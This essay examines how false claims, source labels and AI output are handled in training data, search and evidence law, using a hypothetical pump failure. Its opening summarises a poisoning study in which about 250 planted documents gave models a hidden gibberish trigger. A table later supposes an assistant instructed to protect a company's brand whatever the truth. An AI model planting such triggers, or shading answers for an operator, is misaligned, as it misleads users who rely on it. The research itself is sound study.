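False claims are harder to filter than dangerous subjects. A filter can recognise a page about viruses from its vocabulary, but a page that gives the wrong year for the founding of a town looks like one that gives the right year. A filter may also need to be extremely thorough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The result shows that planted documents can do harm even when they are a tiny share of the collection, although the study tested a hidden trigger rather than a false belief.

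Tian and Rizoiu's corrections fixed their models' answers but not the models' decisions, which is also a good reason to remove falsehoods before training instead of correcting them later.

The main drawback of filtering is that it also removes good text, and does so unevenly. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods that developers use to reduce harmful content. The methods did reduce it, but they also left groups vulnerable to discrimination more underrepresented in the data, perhaps because a complaint about an insult often contains the same words as the insult.

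Filters for "quality" have a similar problem. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) applied a version of the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores also didn't reflect how factual a text was, so it excluded some people's writing without making the rest more accurate.

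Practical knowledge can be lost for the same reason. A technician who knows that a certain pump stops when its filter gets wet may have written this down only once, in a badly spelled forum post. If developers remove such posts, the model may repeat what the manual says and leave out how the pump actually behaves.

Training on bad text can also help a model recognise it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes training one-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The models trained on a moderate amount represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to steer them away from it afterwards. After steering, they were less toxic than models trained only on clean text, for a similar loss of general ability. The experiment studied abuse, not falsehood, but a model trained without any rumours may likewise be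 worse at recognising them.

Labels would let developers keep doubtful text while warning the model about it. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a model learned less from a source whose earlier definitions had been wrong, so labels can affect what a model learns. But the model also learned the reliable source's mistakes too readily. Labels therefore seem best suited to text of mixed quality, where removal would lose a lot of useful information. Removal suits deliberate fabrications that developers can identify with confidence.

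### Removing pages from search results

Mistakes are easier to fix in search, because someone can put a page back without training a new model. But a filter can still make a single answer much worse. Suppose the assistant's search tool keeps only pages from established organisations. In the pump case, it would keep the company's press statement and the lawyers' report. It would drop the forum post, the operator's private letter, and the maintenance log if someone had posted a photograph of it on the forum. The two denials would lower the probability of a failure only from 0.2 to 0.17, even if they were independent. The letter and the log together would have raised it above 0.99, even allowing for a small chance that the photograph was forged. The filter would remove the best evidence because the people who saw the pump weren't writing for publication.

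Labels avoid this loss, though they don't always control a model's response. The warning in the dog study only partly worked, while GPT-4o's own labels in Jiao and colleagues' test prevented nearly all the overconfident answers. The labels may have worked better because a specific label, such as "one anonymous guess", identifies what is wrong with the evidence, which a general warning to be careful does not.

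Developers can check whether a label works by having the model answer once with the labelled post and once without it. With the likelihood ratio of 2.9 from the English list, the post should raise the probability of a failure from 0.2 to about 0.42. If the model's estimate rises to 0.45, the label is working. If it rises to 0.9, the developers should improve the label or keep the post away from the model that writes the answer. A judge does something similar when she sends the jury out, hears disputed evidence, and then decides whether the jurors should hear it.

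One test doesn't settle every question, because the harm depends on what the user will do with the answer. Someone who needs to inspect the pump at any probability above one third should do so whether the answer is 0.42 or 0.9, but the difference could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to sue the company.

When an American judge excludes evidence, the party that offered it normally has to put its substance on the record, so that an appeal court can decide whether the judge was wrong. A search filter should keep a similar record of which pages it removed and why. If the forum poster later turns out to be the technician who wrote the log, someone can find the post and reconsider it.

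## Whether a model's own answer is hearsay

When the assistant answers the user, it becomes a source. Suppose the user later sues the company and testifies, "The assistant told me that the pump failed before the fire." If a neighbour had told the user this, the testimony would be hearsay. Testimony about what the assistant said probably isn't hearsay, for a reason unrelated to the assistant's reliability.

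### The tack on the map

Under Rule 801, only a person can make a statement, so courts have mostly held that a machine's own output is not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. The prosecution produced a Google Earth image with a tack at the GPS coordinates of the arrest, north of the border. The appeal court reasoned that a tack placed and labelled by hand would be hearsay, because a person would be asserting that this was the spot. But the program had placed this tack, so no person had made the assertion.

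The program could still be wrong. The court thought Rule 901(b)(9) dealt with this, since it lets a party authenticate evidence by showing that the process behind it "produces an accurate result". But lawyers seem to use the rule rarely. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026) found only nineteen federal opinions since 2020 that discussed authentication under the rule, and the party offering the evidence had relied on it in just two.

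A language model's answer often contains people's statements. If the assistant answers "An engineer said that the pump failed", the sentence is the machine's, but the engineer's statement still needs a hearsay exception before anyone can use it to prove the failure. If the assistant answers from its training, there may be no engineer to identify, because thousands of people may have written the text that shaped the answer, and perhaps none of them made this claim. A lawyer could call the answer multiple hearsay on a huge scale, or a new claim that no person has made. The wording of Rule 801 fits the second description better, so an answer with no traceable source may face the fewest hearsay objections.

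### How a machine can mislead

Roth (2017), in *Machine Testimony*, argues that courts have forced machine output into categories that don't suit it, treating it as hearsay, physical evidence or a method behind a human expert's opinion, and that jurors don't get the information they need to decide whether to believe the machine. A machine has no dishonest character and doesn't forget as people do. But Roth points out that its programming can lead it to convey something false, that its output can be ambiguous, and that it can misanalyse an event because of an error in its design, inputs or operation.

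For a language model, the comparison with the four testimonial dangers looks roughly like this.

| Danger in a person | Nearest danger in a language model | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty perception | Its inputs are wrong or incomplete | The search tool returns only the company's pages |
| Faulty memory | Training blurs a fact or loses its source | The assistant confuses this plant with another |
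| Unclear wording | It repeats an ambiguous word without settling the meaning | "Failed" may refer to an inspection |
| Insincerity | Its training or instructions favour an answer whether or not it is true | The company runs the assistant and has told it to protect the brand |

The last row doesn't require the model to intend anything. Some machine problems also have no good human equivalent. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules mentions processes that nobody can interpret and "function creep", in which people use a system for a purpose its makers never intended.

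In *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Roth warns that algorithmic tools can appear more reliable than they are, because they look objective and their workings are secret. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth groups machine output with statements by absent people and information from animals. Cross-examination can't expose the flaws in any of them. A police dog that barks at a suitcase can't explain what it smelled, and neither an absent engineer nor an AI assistant will be in the witness box. On this view, courts need better ways to examine all three, whether or not Rule 801 classifies them as hearsay.

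### An opinion with no expert

The Advisory Committee prefers a different comparison. In May 2026 it reported that the hearsay rule is "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output, because the solution to hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This looks backwards at first, since courts exclude the engineer's remark precisely because nobody can cross-examine the engineer. But excluding the remark gives a party a reason to find the engineer and bring them to court. Excluding a program's output can't produce a witness who doesn't exist. (A lawyer could question a language model, as Cohen and colleagues had one model question another, but the replies would be more output from the same process.)

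The committee thinks AI output is more like an expert's opinion than hearsay. Rule 702 already requires experts to show that their methods, including any AI they used, are reliable. But if a police officer who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system reports the match, no expert testifies, so Rule 702 may not apply.

To close this gap, the committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same evidence would have had to meet them. It exempted simple scientific instruments. Some commentators thought there was no problem yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Most agreed that "machine-generated" was too broad.

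The redraft of May 2026 covers only artificial intelligence. The party offering an AI system's output would have to show that the output helps the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. The party would normally need an expert to show this, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to notify its opponent in advance. The committee's draft note recommends that courts usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless an expert can show how developers trained the system and that its error rate is low.

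Another question in the note is whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar to the case. For an AI assistant, this is probably the most important question. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions about well-known history, but only 60% of the time on last week's accidents, and errs equally in both directions. Its answer that the pump failed has a likelihood ratio of 19 at 95% accuracy and 1.5 at 60%. If the assistant is the user's only source, a ratio of 19 would raise the probability of a failure from 0.2 to 0.83, while a ratio of 1.5 would raise it only to 0.27. A good general test score could therefore badly mislead someone who asks about the fire.

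The committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment yet, and to have technical experts examine it in the autumn. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. The rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. It may never take effect, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Ontario is drafting its own rules for civil cases, and Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the text was due in November.

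A separate American draft covers disputes over whether an item is a deepfake. A party that called a video fake would first have to produce some evidence, and its opponent would then have to show that the video was more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this draft back too, because the problem has rarely come up. Only 15 of 931 judges who answered a survey had faced such a challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

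### Should the hearsay rule cover machines after all?

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would widen the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, then use the existing framework to decide which ones to admit. His abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator, though the hearsay rule would generally stop the officer from repeating the same conclusion from a colleague.

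Most exceptions to the hearsay rule are hard to apply to a model's answer because they assume a human speaker. The Haub Advocacy Blog gives the example of excited utterances, since an AI system doesn't get startled. The exception for dying declarations has the same problem, because it relies on the speaker's fear of dying with a lie on their conscience, which an AI system doesn't have.

This is a good objection to some exceptions, but not to the routine-records exception or the residual one, which don't depend on a speaker's fear or excitement. The output of an automatic monitor that the plant's engineers rely on every day could qualify under both, while a chatbot's guess about who committed a crime would be unlikely to qualify under either. If judges applied the exceptions this way, Bellin's approach and the committee's would often lead to the same decision.

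*Beyond Cross-Examination* supports a related proposal by the law professors Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn for a "process-based hearsay rule", which would let opponents examine a standardised process directly. But it questions whether evidence divides neatly into people and processes. A human expert's opinion also depends on the articles the expert has read, the teachers who trained them and the informants who gave them background. A model's answer is a similar mixture, so checking it requires looking at both the system and the people whose statements it used.

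### The analyst who had left

The closest human parallel to a model that summarises documents is an expert witness in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). A laboratory analyst had tested substances that police found in a raid, but she had left the laboratory by the time of the trial, so the prosecution called another analyst. He hadn't done the tests, so he read her notes and report, told the jury what she had done, and gave his own opinion that the substances were illegal drugs. The Arizona court allowed this because it thought her statements only explained the basis of his opinion.

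The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The absent analyst's statements supported his opinion only if they were true, so the prosecution was using them for their truth. The constitutional right to confront witnesses applies only if the statements were also "testimonial", and the Court left that question to the Arizona courts.

Lower courts have since split over whether an expert can still rely on a testimonial report without telling the jury about it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules found that most appear not to allow it. Rule 703 normally lets experts rely on inadmissible hearsay if others in their field would reasonably do so, but strictly limits how much of it they can disclose. The committee expects the Supreme Court to settle the question and has put off any change to the rule.

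An assistant that answers "the pump failed, as the maintenance log shows" is in the second analyst's position. The technician's entry supports the answer only if the entry is correct, and repeating it fluently doesn't make it more likely to be correct. Suppose the user has already read the log, which raised their probability of a failure from 0.2 to 0.96. If they treat the assistant's answer as a second witness with the same likelihood ratio of 90, the probability rises to 0.9995, even though the answer adds no new information about the pump.

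The assistant may still add something by comparing documents or noticing a contradiction, just as a second analyst might notice a mistake in the first one's method. The user can tell what it added only if it discloses its sources. Rule 703 limits disclosure to protect jurors from hearsay, but an assistant that hid its sources would leave the user just as dependent on them and less able to notice.

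### Does a model testify?

Philosophers disagree about whether a model's answer is testimony. Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate. Bell presumes, while admitting that it isn't certain, that current AI systems have no genuine mental states and therefore no intentions. If that is right, learning about the pump from the assistant is more like reading a gauge than listening to a witness.

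One response is to change the concepts. Ori Freiman has coined the term "AI-testimony", and Rico Hauswald has revised the idea of an epistemic authority (someone whose superior knowledge gives us reason to defer to them) so that AI can qualify. Bell doubts that new definitions help much with practical questions, such as which of two AI systems to believe. He suggests reasoning about a model *as if* it were a human testifier, while keeping track of the differences. Scientists similarly treat gas molecules as tiny billiard balls without believing that the molecules have all the properties of billiard balls.

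Bell's approach works well for likelihood ratios, which don't depend on whether the model meant anything by its answer, but it fails where an inference depends on motives the model may not have. The assistant has no job to lose by writing "I was wrong about the pump", so its admission doesn't deserve the extra weight the operator's did.

### When a model reports on itself

Models also make statements about themselves. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) proposes that such a statement can count as evidence for what it reports only if it is about the model that produces it and depends on the state it reports. Similarly, a person's remark about the weather is evidence about the weather only because the weather is one of the reasons they made it.

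Šekrst tested this on statements about consciousness, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo 2 families, whose developers had published the models' training text and intermediate versions. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the huge text collections the models first learned from, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that OLMo's developers chose for later training. Training on those dialogues made the model talk about itself as an AI by default. A further stage, which trained it to prefer some answers over others, suppressed claims to be conscious.

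The tuned model's self-descriptions remained fragile. Removing the formatting that marks an assistant's turn changed them more than any of Šekrst's rewordings of the question did. When asked to write its own diary, the model described a typical human day.

Šekrst concludes that the untrained models' reports fail the first condition, while the trained models' reports depend on the question's framing and show no sign of depending on an inner state. Denials are therefore no better as evidence than claims to be conscious. If training makes a model deny consciousness whether or not it is conscious, the likelihood ratio is one, and the denial is not evidence either way. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently. Šekrst would accept a model as a counterexample if its reports stayed the same across framings and training had not made them do so.

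The same conditions apply to a more ordinary report, "I relied on the maintenance log." This one is easier to test because a developer can remove the log and ask the question again. If the answer and its confidence don't change, the log may have played no part, or the operator's letter may have been enough by itself. "I learned this from an engineering manual" is much harder to test, and training may not have preserved the source's name. A model that answers from training should therefore make that clear and not name a source it can't check.

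### Grammar that marks hearsay

English speakers can state something without saying how they know it. About a quarter of the world's languages have evidentials, which are grammatical markers of the speaker's source, according to van Elswyk's *Testimony and grammatical evidentials*. Some of these languages require them. In Tariana, spoken in north-west Amazonia, a speaker who says that José played football must use a verb form that shows whether they saw the game, perceived it some other way, inferred it, assumed it or heard about it from someone. People in the region complain that outsiders speaking Portuguese, which has no such markers, aren't explicit enough and often "lie".

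An assistant didn't perceive the pump, so it can use only the last three Tariana categories. It has the technician's log entry as a report, and it can infer a failure from the urgent order for a replacement. If it remembers from training that pumps of this type often fail, "assumed" is perhaps the nearest category. English has no compulsory endings for these categories, but "a technician wrote", "this suggests" and "from general knowledge" make the same distinctions. Some grammars make fewer distinctions. In Turkish, *pompa bozulmuş* can mean that the speaker heard that the pump had broken down, or worked it out from a puddle on the floor, so a model writing in Turkish would still need to add whether it was relying on a report or an inference.

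Marking a claim as hearsay can also show that the speaker isn't vouching for it. In Cuzco Quechua, a speaker can say that it is raining, add a hearsay marker, and continue "but I don't believe it" without contradiction. Van Elswyk uses such cases to argue against definitions of testimony that require speakers to offer their own word as evidence. In one example, a Cheyenne speaker, Chelsea, passes on what she has heard about where Annie lives and makes clear that she has no opinion herself. Her listener still learns something, but the only evidence Chelsea offers is that she heard it.

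The wording of a citation determines whether a model is only reporting a claim or also vouching for it. "A forum poster claims that the pump failed" reports only what the poster said, while "The pump failed", with a link to the same post, also presents the failure as something the model considers established.

A listener can also have trouble disputing the marker. If a Quechua speaker reports having heard that Inés visited her sister, the reply "That's not true" can deny the visit, but not that the speaker heard about it. Readers of an AI answer may similarly argue about the pump without checking whether the cited page mentions it.

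### Do the cited pages support the answer?

The pages a language model cites often don't fully support its answer. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, checked seven models' answers to 800 medical questions against the pages they cited. Depending on the model, 50 to 90% of the answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, the cited pages did not support about 30% of individual statements and did not fully support nearly half of the answers.

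Those two figures suggest that the errors cluster. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time, instead of about half the time. A reader who finds one bad citation should therefore be more suspicious of the others in the same answer.

AI assistants had similar trouble with news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. Both studies tested systems that are now more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

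Even perfect citations would show only that a model represented its sources correctly. The forum post fully supports the sentence "The pump failed before the fire", but its author may have invented the engineer.

### Two answers about the pump

Here is a bad answer to the user's question:

> Multiple sources, including official company records and more than twenty news reports, confirm that the pump failed two hours before the fire, after the operator ignored an alarm. The company denies this.

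The "official company records" are one technician's log entry. The news reports seem to repeat a single agency story, so they can't confirm one another. The answer includes an accusation the user didn't ask about, that the operator ignored an alarm, and omits that this comes from the operator's own letter. It also places the ignored alarm before the failure, although the operator admitted only to ignoring an alarm about a pump that had already stopped. It gives no reason to believe the records over the company's denial.

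The assistant also has to choose how confident to sound. The log and the letter together give a probability above 0.99 if they are independent, but the technician may have written the entry because the operator reported the stop. "Very probably" is reasonable in either case. A better answer would be:

> The pump very probably failed before the fire. A technician wrote in the plant's maintenance log that it stopped two hours before the fire, and the operator on shift told a colleague in a letter that it had stopped. One of them may have relied on the other, and "stopped" could mean that someone switched the pump off. The company maintains that all its equipment was working until the fire, and its lawyers reported no sign of a failure, but both had a strong reason to deny one. About twenty news articles also report a failure, but they add little because they seem to repeat one agency story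 with no clear source. The plant's temperature readings from that afternoon would be a good check.

One sentence is enough for a user in a hurry: "Very probably, because a technician's log entry and an operator's letter both describe a stopped pump, though the company denies it."
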